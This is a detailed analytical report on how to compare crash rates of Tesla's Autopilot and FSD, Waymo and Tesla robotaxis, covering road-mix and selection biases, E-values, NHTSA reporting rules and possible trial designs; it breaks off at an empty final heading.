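Tesla's published figures for Autopilot let outsiders compare driving with the system on and off. In an early official comparison, NHTSA reported in January 2017 that Teslas had almost 40% fewer airbag crashes per mile after receiving Autosteer, the steering component of Autopilot. Independent analysts obtained the underlying data through a lawsuit and concluded in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* that the finding was not well-founded, citing problems with the data on the cars' mileage when Autosteer was installed.

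In Tesla's quarterly reports for July 2018 to March 2021, Teslas averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than with only the active safety features running. Noah Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* adjusts this figure in three steps.

1. He estimated where people used Autopilot. In a study of 28 camera-equipped cars, 25 of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of hand-driven miles. He treated these roads as freeways.
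2. He estimated how much safer freeways are. A national study that recorded about 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014 gave 386 serious or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, about twice as many.
3. He recalculated both Tesla rates as if the cars had driven 28% of their miles on freeways, the share in the national study.

In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Autopilot's rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If crashes are 2.01 times as frequent off freeways, the rate was 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. With 28% of miles on freeways, the overall rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6. The hand-driven rate changes only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those cars already drove a similar mix of roads. Autopilot's rate is then 22% lower than the hand-driven rate, compared with 51% lower before the adjustment.

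Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduces the average advantage from 43% to 10%. The adjusted advantage was about 2% through the end of 2019 and about 19% afterwards.

Autopilot's average advantage of 10% depends on the factor of 2.01 and would disappear at a factor of about 2.3. Tesla's 2025 counts imply that hand-driven Teslas had major collisions about 3.5 times as often off highways as on them. Tesla defines highways more narrowly than Goodall did, so its factor doesn't transfer directly, but the higher figure makes even a 10% benefit doubtful. Goodall could not calculate a reliable factor for airbag crashes alone, because the national recordings contain only about nine of them.

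Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 48% were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed US drivers, and fewer than 1% were under 25, the age group that crashes most. Reweighting to the national age mix raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This matters when comparing Teslas with the average car, but it makes little difference when comparing Autopilot with hand driving, because he applied the same owners' ages to both.

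Until January 2023, Tesla reported separate crash rates for manual driving with active safety features, which averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles, and without them, which averaged 69.7. It then replaced both with a single rate for all driving without Autopilot. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) works out what this change implied.

In 8 of the 11 quarters, the new combined rate was higher than both of the old rates. It should have fallen between them and close to the lower one, because Tesla's automatic braking turns on at the start of every drive. The new rate averaged about 71. Tesla said it had removed duplicate crashes, faulty mileage records and crashes in which no restraint deployed. Goodall could not tell whether that accounts for the change or whether some hand-driven crashes and miles were missing. Over those 11 quarters, the revision widened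 Autopilot's unadjusted advantage from 43% to 62%.

The revision also affects the most favourable result for Autopilot. Lennox and colleagues applied Goodall's method to figures downloaded in May 2023, after the revision, and found that Autopilot's crash rate on highways started about 21% lower than that of hand-driven Teslas and that the gap grew. In their model, hand-driven Teslas have about 40 crashes per 100 million highway miles. The old rate for cars with active safety features would give about 29, so much of the advantage they found comes from the revised category that Goodall could not explain.

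### How people supervise

Researchers have put cameras in cars and interviewed owners to study the driver separately from the software. Most of the camera studies date from 2017 to 2021 and cover older systems, and their results conflict.

In one study that Lennox and colleagues review, 64% of drivers' glances were at the road ahead with partial automation on, compared with 76% when they drove by hand. In another, people using Autopilot kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time, which the researchers considered normal. The first study reports a share of glances and the second a share of time, so a driver who takes long looks at the road between quick mirror checks could score low on the first measure and high on the second.

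The findings on side tasks are no more consistent. Ten people new to Volvo's system used their phones and the car's centre controls more over four weeks than when driving by hand. Some used the system less over time, so the researchers left them out of the later analysis, which may have exaggerated the change. Other long-running studies found no increase in side tasks. Experience may matter, since one experiment found that people already used to partial automation were more aware of their surroundings with it on. Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than by hand in similar conditions, according to a study that Cicchino cites.

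Interviews give more detail about why people stop watching. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and an early version of FSD. Some users knowingly evaded the check that their hands were on the wheel. Others used the system in unsafe places because they did not understand its limits. The interviews show that such behaviour exists, but a sample of 103 volunteers cannot establish how common it is among more than a million subscribers.

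Looking at the road is only the first part of a takeover. The driver must then recognise the software's mistake, decide what to do and act. Koopman gives no measurement for FSD to support his view that this can take well over five seconds. Glance studies cannot measure this time either, because a driver can look straight at a hazard while expecting the car to deal with it.

### What Tesla's attention figures measure

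Tesla's European dossier is more reassuring. It reports that drivers had received a monitoring warning in the preceding seven seconds in only 2.5% of the 513 million lane changes FSD made in North America. In 0.6%, the car had asked the driver to look at the road.

These percentages measure how often Tesla's software warned drivers for inattention, so a stricter monitor would produce more warnings from the same drivers. They cover only the moments before lane changes, and Tesla gives no equivalent figures for people driving by hand. Even so, 2.5% amounts to about 13 million lane changes that began within seconds of a warning.

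Tesla cites the low percentage to support its request that European regulators let FSD start manoeuvres regardless of what the monitoring system has detected about the driver's state. If attention does fall, that exemption would let the car change lanes when the driver is least ready to intervene.

Tesla also reports 67% fewer "fatigue events" per mile on highways with FSD than in hand-driven Teslas with active safety features. Drivers may be less tired when software does the steering, or the warnings may keep them alert. But Tesla's drowsiness feature detects fatigue from driving patterns as well as the cabin camera. If the count relies on those patterns, tired drivers will be harder to detect when the software is driving. Drivers who are rested but no longer paying attention would not count as fatigued.

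In Europe, more than 90% of Tesla's test drivers made at least one safety check, such as looking in a mirror, through a side window or at the car's screen, before the car crossed a lane line. These drivers were trained staff whose job was to watch the system, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what customers will do after a year of uneventful commuting.

### How drivers and software mask each other

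A crash record covers the software and its driver together, so attentive drivers can make weak software look good. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study of 26 professional safety drivers in automated test vehicles. The drivers learned to steer or brake before the software made its usual mistakes, and they shared tips with one another. These workarounds kept the vehicles out of trouble, but they can also hide design faults from the manufacturer and regulators.

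Better software can make drivers less attentive. If a system makes a tenth as many errors but its drivers miss ten times as large a share of them, the crash rate stays the same. If they miss twenty times as large a share, the crash rate doubles.

Most drivers will never see a serious mistake, so they have good reason to relax. Koopman's figures for November 2025 imply an average of about 2,200 FSD miles for each US car that had the feature, although many owners drove far more and others none. If the system made one dangerous error per 100,000 miles, only about one car in 45 would have had one over that distance. Experience would have taught the other owners to trust the system.

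How far drivers' attention falls in practice is still unknown. In an early case study, the researcher Mica Endsley recorded only her own use of Autopilot. At first she could look around and notice more of the traffic, but over time her mind wandered and she began texting and adjusting the navigation. A larger test would have to expose ordinary owners who had used a reliable system for months to a software error at a known moment, on a track or in a simulator, and count how many corrected it in time.

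## How the choice of drivers, roads and moments biases crash rates

A crash rate depends on who was driving, where and when, as well as on the system. A selection effect is a difference in crash rates that comes from the choice of drivers, roads and moments rather than from the system. A robotaxi company decides where, when and in what weather its cars run. With a driver-assist system, people decide whether to buy it, when to switch it on and when to take over. Some of these choices make a system look safer than it is, and others make it look less safe.

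### Choices a robotaxi company makes

The choice of city matters most when the benchmark is a national average. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), and the national average is about three times the Boston rate. Compared with that average, a company's cars that were exactly as safe as local drivers would look about two-thirds safer in Boston and about three times as dangerous in Memphis.

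The choice of streets within a city can bias crash rates up or down, as it did for Waymo in San Francisco when the service spread from the quiet Sunset district to busier ones.

Comparisons that ignore time of day are biased against robotaxis, which are busy when human crash rates are highest. Chen and colleagues lacked the data to adjust for hour and place together. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since made that adjustment for four counties in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average at weekends. The share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo as for people.

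Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo's public comparison, which adjusts for place but not hour, also shows 82% fewer injury crashes. The choice of hours therefore seems to explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

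Robotaxis stop running in the worst weather, which favours them in comparisons of crash rates. This has probably had little effect on Waymo's results so far, but those results come from cities with mild weather.

A company can also withdraw its cars from a kind of road after they do badly there, as Waymo did with freeways in November 2026. If a fleet had been crashing often on freeways, its overall crash rate would fall after the withdrawal without any change to the software. This doesn't affect Waymo's published comparison, which leaves out freeways.

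### How far a benchmark from the same streets helps

A company's choice of area biases the comparison less when the human benchmark comes from the same streets. If the company picks streets where everyone crashes half as often, its own rate and the benchmark both fall by half, so the ratio between them stays the same. The choice favors the company only if it lowers the software's crash rate by a larger proportion than the human rate.

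Different conditions are difficult for software and for people, so a wide, well-marked street where drunk drivers often crash at night may be easy for a robotaxi. If a company opens first where its software does best, the ratio of its crash rate to that of human drivers will be accurate for those streets but too favourable as a guide to the rest of the city.

Waymo and the human benchmark also don't cover exactly the same roads within an area. In mid-2024, Waymo's operating domain included nearly all non-freeway roads with speed limits up to 50 mph, while the benchmark covered all surface streets. Any surface roads with higher limits therefore added crashes and miles only to the benchmark. If serious crashes are more common on those roads, this makes Waymo look better.

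Robotaxis also stop at the kerb to collect and drop off passengers far more often than commuters do, which probably exposes them to more collisions. Comparing them with taxi drivers would correct for this, but according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, no public source gives crashes and miles for taxis or human ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash severities.

Comparing crash rates at the same hour does not account for differences between drivers. Of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided, 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more drivers are tired or drunk. A sober person who takes a robotaxi home at 2 a.m. instead of driving should expect a smaller benefit than the comparison suggests.

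### Choices an owner makes

People who buy driver assistance differ from those who don't, including in age. Drivers under 25 have 1,413 serious or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 531 for those aged 25 to 39, according to the national recordings in Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. Few Tesla owners are under 25, which makes Teslas look safer when compared with the average car.

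The direction of the bias is less clear in comparisons between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas driven by hand. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be older and live in richer areas with better roads, which would make the system look safer. He also cites anecdotal evidence that drunk people use FSD to get home. Their trips would make the system look worse if they crashed more often than other FSD users, although the same people might have crashed even more often driving by hand.

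Crash rates also depend on when drivers use the system and when it can operate. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers as well. Some driver-assist features do not work in rain or snow. Drivers often switched Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, and crashes are more common during both. In each case the harder miles are counted as manual driving, which makes the system look safer.

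Tesla's counts suggest that conditions affect collision rates on highways. If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, the variance of the daily count (a measure of how much it changes from day to day) is about equal to its average. That was true of hand-driven Teslas on all three classes of street in 2025. On highways, they averaged 8.0 major collisions a day, but the variance was 3.7 times the average. Some days had many more collisions than chance would explain, probably because of snow and ice, or because several Teslas were in the same pile-up.

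If owners drive by hand on bad-weather days, some of FSD's 45% advantage on highways comes from the weather. The 142 highway collisions with FSD on are too few to show whether FSD also crashes more on those days. On streets, the choice of day seems to matter little, although the choice of hour or junction could still matter.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds before impact, so the timing of a takeover can determine which record the crash goes on. Moving 50 collisions from FSD's record to the manual one would lower FSD's 2025 count of major collisions by 13% but raise the manual count by only 0.4%. The rule can also add crashes to FSD's record, as when a driver takes over and crashes through their own mistake three seconds later.

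### A worked case of a system with no effect

Drivers' choices about when to use a system can produce a large apparent safety benefit even within a single class of road, where adjusting for the mix of roads cannot help. In an invented example, 80% of the miles on one class of road are easy, with 0.5 crashes per million miles, and 20% are hard, with 2.5. The system has no effect on safety, and drivers switch it on for 30% of the easy miles and 5% of the hard ones. The table shows the results over 100 million miles.

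| | Easy miles (millions) | Hard miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 24 | 1 | 12 + 2.5 = 14.5 | 0.58 |
| Driven by hand | 56 | 19 | 28 + 47.5 = 75.5 | 1.01 |
| All miles | 80 | 20 | 90 | 0.90 |

The system looks 42% safer than driving by hand. That is within the range of Tesla's reductions in major collisions, which run from 40% to 69% depending on the road class. Even a system that raised the crash rate by 20% on every mile would look 31% safer.

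Small changes in the drivers' habits have large effects on the comparison. If they used the system on only 1% of the hard miles, it would look 49% safer, which matches FSD's advantage after adjusting for the mix of roads. If two of the 14.5 crashes with the system on instead happened just after the driver took over and were counted as manual driving, it would look 52% safer.

The bias also changes as drivers come to trust a system. If they used it on 15% of the hard miles instead of 5%, its apparent advantage would shrink from 42% to 25%, with no change in the software or the roads. A company's crash rate may therefore rise even while its software improves, because owners are using it in harder places.

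The example shows that selection alone could produce results like Tesla's, but not that it did. In the example, hard miles are five times as dangerous as easy ones, and the share of hard miles driven with the system on is one-sixth the share of easy miles. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the real differences are that large.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Statisticians have a way to ask how large the differences would need to be. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is the minimum strength that an unmeasured cause would need in order to explain a result away completely. The E stands for "evidence", according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023). *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula for a ratio R greater than 1:

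*E = R + √(R × (R − 1))*

FSD's ratio for major collisions, adjusted for the mix of roads, is 0.51 (0.508 before rounding). Because it is below 1, E is calculated from its inverse, 1.97, which gives 1.97 + √(1.97 × 0.97), or about 3.4. To explain the whole difference, an unmeasured condition would have to be at least 3.4 times as common in hand-driven miles as in FSD miles on the same class of road, and also multiply the crash rate by at least 3.4. Allowing for chance in FSD's collision count lowers E to about 3.0.

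The more dangerous a condition makes driving, the less common it has to be in hand-driven miles, relative to other miles, to explain the result. A condition that made driving five times as dangerous would need to be 2.6 times as common in hand-driven miles. One that doubled the danger would need to be about 66 times as common, so it could hardly explain the result alone.

The next table applies the formula to several results. The last row, included for comparison, comes from *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026), a study of air pollution and deaths that describes its E-values as similar to those in other observational studies.

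| Result | Rate ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury crashes, adjusted for place and hour | 0.18 | 10.6 |
| FSD, major collisions, adjusted for road class | 0.51 | 3.4 |
| Autopilot, before adjusting for freeway driving | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| Autopilot, after adjusting for freeway driving | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Air pollution, deaths | 1.10 | 1.4 |

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that larger associations deserve more weight because a hidden cause must be stronger to explain them away. Only an extraordinarily strong hidden cause could explain away Waymo's result, but a weak one, such as drivers modestly preferring to use Autopilot in good weather, could explain Autopilot's adjusted advantage of 10%.

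But a fairly large E-value does not rule out confounding. Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower before adjustment, which gives an E-value of 2.9, yet road type explained most of the difference. Driving off freeways only doubled the crash rate, well below 2.9, but off-freeway driving made up 70% of hand-driven miles and 7% of Autopilot miles, a tenfold difference.

An E-value can also make a result look more fragile than it is, because it is calculated for the worst case of how common the hidden cause is. In the invented example, the apparent 42% advantage has an E-value of 2.9. But because hard miles were only a fifth of all miles, they had to be five times as dangerous and about six times as common in hand-driven miles to produce that advantage. A rarer cause would have to be even stronger.

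The crash rate between midnight and 4 a.m. can be six times the average, but people do only 1.5% of their driving in those hours. If a system had no effect on safety and nobody used it during those hours, it would look at most about 8% safer than driving as a whole.

A single condition is unlikely to explain all of FSD's 49% advantage, but several together might, because the E-value covers the combined effect of everything Tesla didn't measure, including traffic, weather, difficult junctions, the driver and the age of the car. Selection probably accounts for part of the 49%, but it would have to be strong and consistent to account for all of it. The E-value doesn't cover crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed or counted as manual because of the five-second rule.

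### Counting every mile of an equipped car

Drivers' choice of when to use the system doesn't bias the crash rate if researchers count all the miles a car drives, with the system on or off. In the invented example, the rate over all miles is 0.90 for cars with and without the system, which correctly shows that the system has no effect. The IIHS, HLDI and PARTS studies that compare cars with and without partial automation use this design. They avoid the bias from when drivers use the system, but not the bias from who buys the better-equipped cars.

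Comparing the same cars before and after they receive the system would also control for differences between buyers. NHTSA's 2017 study of Autosteer used this design and reported a 40% drop in airbag crashes. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found a serious flaw in that calculation. For 8,881 of the 43,781 cars, there was a gap between the last mileage reading before the Autosteer update and the first one after it, and NHTSA left out the miles driven in that gap. The missing miles belonged mostly to cars with few recorded miles before the update, which made the crash rate before Autosteer look too high.

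Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage data. Their rate of airbag crashes rose by 59% after the update, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The earlier rate is probably too low, because a car wrecked before the update could not have received it and so would not be in this group. The increase therefore does not show that Autosteer was dangerous. In the company's statistical model, cars with more miles were also less likely to have had an airbag crash, an odd result that raises further doubt about the data.

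The same report cites an HLDI study of insurance claims for the Tesla Model S. Cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer claims for damage to the car itself, but HLDI found no significant difference in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. Those claims also cover all driving, whether or not Autopilot was engaged, and they suggest a much smaller benefit than Tesla's comparisons of engaged and manual miles.

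Tesla's European dossier allows a rough test of FSD. FSD's share of the miles counted there rose from 2% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. If FSD halves major collisions, this increase should have lowered the major collision rate for all miles, engaged and manual, by about 2%. If FSD only takes over the easy miles, the increase should not have changed that rate.

On the same mix of roads, the combined rate fell by about 5%, but the rate for hand-driven Teslas also fell by almost 3%. The data are consistent with FSD preventing some collisions while hand-driven cars became safer for other reasons, but also with all driving becoming safer while FSD had no effect. They also leave out FSD on older hardware. FSD would need a much larger share of the miles before its effect stood out from ordinary year-to-year changes.

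### Comparing the same driver on the same route

Another design compares whether the system was on in each crash with how often the same driver had it on when passing the same place at a similar hour on other days. Suppose a group of drivers used FSD on half of their earlier trips through the places where they later crashed, but FSD was on in only a quarter of the crashes. That would be evidence that FSD lowers the risk of crashing, and differences between drivers, cars and roads could not explain the gap.

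Outside researchers might be able to make a simpler comparison, because several US states have added a field for driver assistance to their crash forms. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) suggests comparing how often the system was on in crashes with how often it is on in ordinary driving by equipped cars. The forms may be unreliable, since drivers forget or misunderstand what was on and officers may not know what to ask. Unless the comparison matched place and time, it would also have the same selection bias as Tesla's figures.

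Tesla has the data to compare driving with and without FSD while matching the driver, the road and the traffic, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison. Its lane-change study matched none of the three. Even a fully matched comparison would leave some bias, because a driver who normally uses FSD at a junction may switch it off on a day when something there looks wrong.

### Randomising or staggering access

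A randomised trial would remove that bias too. Tesla could offer FSD free to a random half of eligible owners who don't subscribe, withhold the free offer from the rest for a year, and compare the two groups' major collisions per mile over all their driving. Owners in the first group would still choose when to use the system, but that would not bias the comparison because it would include their miles with FSD on and off.

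The trial would have to be large. If the owners who get the offer use FSD for 30% of their miles and it halves collisions on those miles, their overall collision rate would be 15% lower. Hand-driven Teslas have about 0.5 major collisions per million miles. At that rate, a trial would need about 1.3 billion miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each car drives 12,000 miles a year, that means running the trial for a year with a little over 100,000 cars in each group. FSD already has far more subscribers than that, so Tesla could probably run such a trial.

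Tesla could also use the staggered release of FSD across countries. Researchers would compare the change in collisions per mile for all Teslas in a country that has just approved FSD with the change over the same months in a country that has not. This is weaker than randomisation, because weather or traffic trends may differ between countries, but Tesla would not have to withhold FSD from customers.

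A ride-hailing app with both robotaxis and human drivers could assign them at random to people requesting the same kind of trip, and count crashes from the moment of dispatch to include the empty miles to each pickup. This would match the streets, hours and weather, although the human drivers would be professionals rather than average motorists.

A software outage unrelated to driving conditions would be a natural experiment. All the owners who would have used the system during those hours would have to drive by hand, and researchers could compare their collisions with those on similar days before and after. The suspension of Waymo's freeway rides would not qualify, because the company stopped them after its cars had trouble there.

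An FSD outage would have to last a long time to show whether FSD changes the number of major collisions. In the third quarter of 2025, owners drove about 7.7 million miles a day with FSD on newer Teslas. Hand-driven Teslas would have had about three major collisions a day over that distance, and Tesla's figures imply about one and a half with FSD. That difference is too small to detect in a single day. Researchers could learn more from a short outage by counting emergency braking, which happens far more often but is only a rough guide to collisions.

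No company or regulator appears to have published a randomised trial, a comparison based on staggered access, or a study of an outage for either robotaxis or supervised driver assistance.

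## Setting the two kinds side by side

Without such experiments, anyone asking whether robotaxis or driver-assist systems crash less has to use existing records. They can count federal crash reports, compare crashes per mile, or compare each system's improvement over its own human benchmark. Counting reports is useless for this comparison, but the other two methods give some information about city streets.

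### Counting federal crash reports

Companies report crashes of both kinds of system to NHTSA on the same form, but they must report a much wider range of crashes for robotaxis than for driver assistance. The table gives the rules in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. "Automated" means Level 3 and above.

| Result of the crash | Automated system | Level 2 system |
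|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Any vehicle towed | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
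| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | Report the next month | No report |

A robotaxi operator must report a crash to NHTSA even if the car only reversed into a pole at 1 mph and scratched its bumper. Tesla doesn't have to report the same crash when a customer's car has FSD on. Nor does it have to report a collision in which both cars need towing, as long as no airbag deploys, nobody goes to hospital and nobody outside the cars is hit. A robotaxi company would have to report that collision within five days.

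These rules greatly affect the totals. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, estimates about 5,425 reported crashes a year for automated systems and 3,704 for Level 2 systems. The automated total includes 2,615 minor crashes of a kind that Level 2 manufacturers don't have to report. Without those, it falls to 2,810, below the Level 2 total. The automated category also includes prototypes and test vehicles with a safety driver aboard.

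Counting only airbag crashes makes Level 2 look much worse, but this ranking is no better than the others because Tesla's customers drove many times as far as Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars have had 79 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed in all their rider-only driving, while Motorhead's count for Tesla's driver-assist systems is 950 in nine months.

For both kinds, a crash is reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, or if someone tried to switch the system on and failed. The 30-second window rarely matters for a robotaxi, whose software drives all the time. But it raises the count for Level 2 driver-assist systems by including crashes that happened well after the driver took over. NHTSA kept the window in 2026 because handing over control takes time and drivers may be confused about whether the system is on.

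Missing reports lower the Level 2 count. Companies have to report a crash only if they know about it, whether from the car's data, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. Robotaxis' own sensors record most contacts, but a manufacturer whose cars send little data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes because it knows of more. This is another reason not to read Tesla's large share of Level 2 reports as a sign that its system is worse than others.

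Tesla redacts the only three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to withhold, and NHTSA keeps them confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request. Without those fields, researchers can't pick out the driver-assist crashes that resemble robotaxi crashes.

Mileage data will remain unavailable for now. NHTSA received fourteen comments on renewing the order, several of which proposed changes, but left it unchanged, saying that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

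### Airbag crashes per mile

Waymo's and Tesla's own published mileage allows a better comparison. Waymo reports that an airbag deployed in its own car in 0.05 crashes per million miles, or about 13 crashes in total. Tesla had 240 major collisions in 706 million non-highway miles with FSD on between January and October 2025, or 0.34 per million miles, about seven times Waymo's rate. Chance can't explain the difference, because the 95% intervals run from about 0.03 to 0.08 for Waymo and from 0.30 to 0.39 for FSD.

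But the two rates differ in much more than the system. The table lists the differences and the system that each one favours.

| Difference | Waymo | FSD (Supervised) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraints counted | Airbags | Airbags and other single-use restraints | Waymo |
| Speed | Mostly streets with limits up to 50 mph | All non-highway roads, including fast rural ones | Waymo |
| Weather | Mostly mild cities, with service suspended in storms | All of North America, though drivers can switch off | Probably Waymo |
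| Dates | All rider-only driving through June 2026 | Ten months of 2025, before later software updates | Probably Waymo |
| Places | Busy parts of five urban areas | City, suburb and countryside | FSD |
| Hours | Many late-night trips | Whenever owners choose | FSD |
| Choice of moment | The car drives the whole trip | Drivers can switch off before a hard stretch | FSD |
| Takeovers | Nobody in the car to correct an error | Driver corrects some errors | FSD |
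| Missing crashes | Operator must report all serious ones | Five-second rule and lost telemetry leave some out | FSD |
| Cars | Waymo's own fleet | Customers' Teslas | Unknown, since airbag triggers vary by model |

Speed probably matters less than it seems. With FSD on, Teslas had 0.14 major collisions per million miles on arterials, 0.38 on urban collectors and 0.60 on local access roads, which are usually the slowest of the three. Even the lowest rate, on arterials, is about three times Waymo's.

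The definition of a restraint may matter more, because Tesla's count includes devices such as seat-belt tensioners, which can fire in crashes too mild to set off an airbag. If only half of the 240 collisions involved an airbag, the FSD rate would be 0.17, still more than three times Waymo's.

Takeovers matter only when estimating how well Tesla's software would drive alone. For that purpose, 0.34 is too low by an unknown amount.

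### Two percentages with different baselines

Comparing each system with human drivers on similar roads removes some of these differences, because each comparison uses roughly the same roads and definition of a crash. Waymo's cars have about 95% fewer airbag crashes than local drivers. Off highways, FSD has 240 major collisions, about 52% fewer than the 495 expected for hand-driven Teslas with active safety features on the same mix of roads.

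Waymo's benchmark covers all local drivers, in cars of every age, while Tesla's covers Tesla owners who drive cars with automatic braking and probably crash less than average.

Comparing the two requires knowing *h*, the crash rate of hand-driven Teslas divided by that of the average driver on the same streets. FSD's crash rate relative to the average driver is then 0.48 × *h*, while Waymo's is about 0.045. The table shows what different values of *h* would imply if FSD's advantage over hand-driven Teslas were the same on Waymo's streets as elsewhere.

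| *h* | FSD relative to the average driver | Waymo relative to FSD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.09 | 0.045 | 1.0 |

Nobody has published a measurement of *h*. Swiss Re's claims data for newer cars of all makes would put *h* at a little over 0.8. Tesla owners are older than the average driver, which might lower *h* further.

The two systems would be equally safe only if *h* were about 0.09, meaning that people driving Teslas by hand had about a tenth as many airbag crashes as other drivers on the same streets. That is hard to believe. On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars therefore very probably have fewer airbag crashes per mile than Teslas with FSD on and a driver supervising, unless FSD does far better on those streets than elsewhere. Correcting for drivers' choices about when to use FSD would probably widen the gap.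 No such comparison is possible yet for freeways.

Waymo and FSD could both be compared with the same human drivers on the same streets. Tesla could make this comparison because it records where its customers drive and Waymo publishes its miles by map cell. Tesla would calculate airbag deployments per mile for FSD and for hand-driven Teslas within Waymo's service areas, weighting both rates by Waymo's miles in each cell. Dividing Waymo's rate and FSD's rate by the hand-driven rate would give two ratios with the same human baseline.

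### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors aboard

Tesla's robotaxis are the closest link between the two records. According to Motorhead, they use a modified version of FSD, but Tesla reports their crashes under the rules for automated systems, as Waymo does. When the service opened in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor rode in the front seat.

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had been in 14 reported crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compared this rate with two averages for human drivers. The robotaxis look four times worse against Tesla's figure of 229,000 miles between minor collisions, and eight times worse against a federal figure of 500,000 miles between crashes.

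Each multiple compares different kinds of crash. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph, but two of the 14 robotaxi crashes involved cars reversing into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph. The 500,000-mile figure covers only police-reported crashes, as Electrek notes in its version of the comparison.

The comparison changes when other human crash rates are used. The 14 crashes amount to 17.5 per million miles, about a quarter of the rate that Cruise found for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco when it counted every contact. If the share of police-reportable crashes was the same as in Jang's sample, between 19% and 25%, about three of the 14 would be police-reportable. That is 3.8 per million miles, close to the 3.48 that IIHS found for human drivers in Austin. But three crashes in 800,000 miles are compatible with any rate from about 0.8 to 11 per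 million, so the early record doesn't show whether the robotaxis were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

The injury reports don't settle the comparison either. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) lists two crashes with minor injuries. Reported severity can also change. Tesla first described a 2 mph collision with an SUV in July 2025 as property damage only, and later added that someone had gone to hospital.

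The mileage is even less certain than the crash count. Electrek read about 500,000 total miles by November 2025 off a chart in Tesla's quarterly results, while Gioino gives 700,000 for the same month. Gioino's figure counts only paid miles, which would leave out the trips between passengers. If Tesla's cars drove empty as often as Waymo's do in California, the true distance could be nearly twice Gioino's figure, which would cut the crash rate by nearly half.

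The monitors in Tesla's robotaxis complicate the comparison further, because the crash record leaves out errors that they caught, just as the FSD record leaves out errors that drivers caught. Electrek found that a monitor was aboard in all 17 of the robotaxi crashes that Tesla reported between July 2025 and March 2026. The monitors were doing a job and were probably more alert than a Tesla owner on a familiar commute, so the robotaxi record may leave out a larger share of the software's errors.

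Tesla made the narratives of those 17 crashes public in May 2026 by withdrawing its confidentiality claims. In at least two of them, a remote worker was driving the car, with a monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. By November, Motorhead had found five such crashes. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the worker took control.

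Motorhead objects that Tesla reported all five crashes with its automated system engaged. The 30-second rule may explain this, if the software had been driving shortly before each crash. The crashes belong in the record of Tesla's service, but they are evidence that the software got stuck, not that it steered into something. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

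### Tesla's robotaxis without monitors

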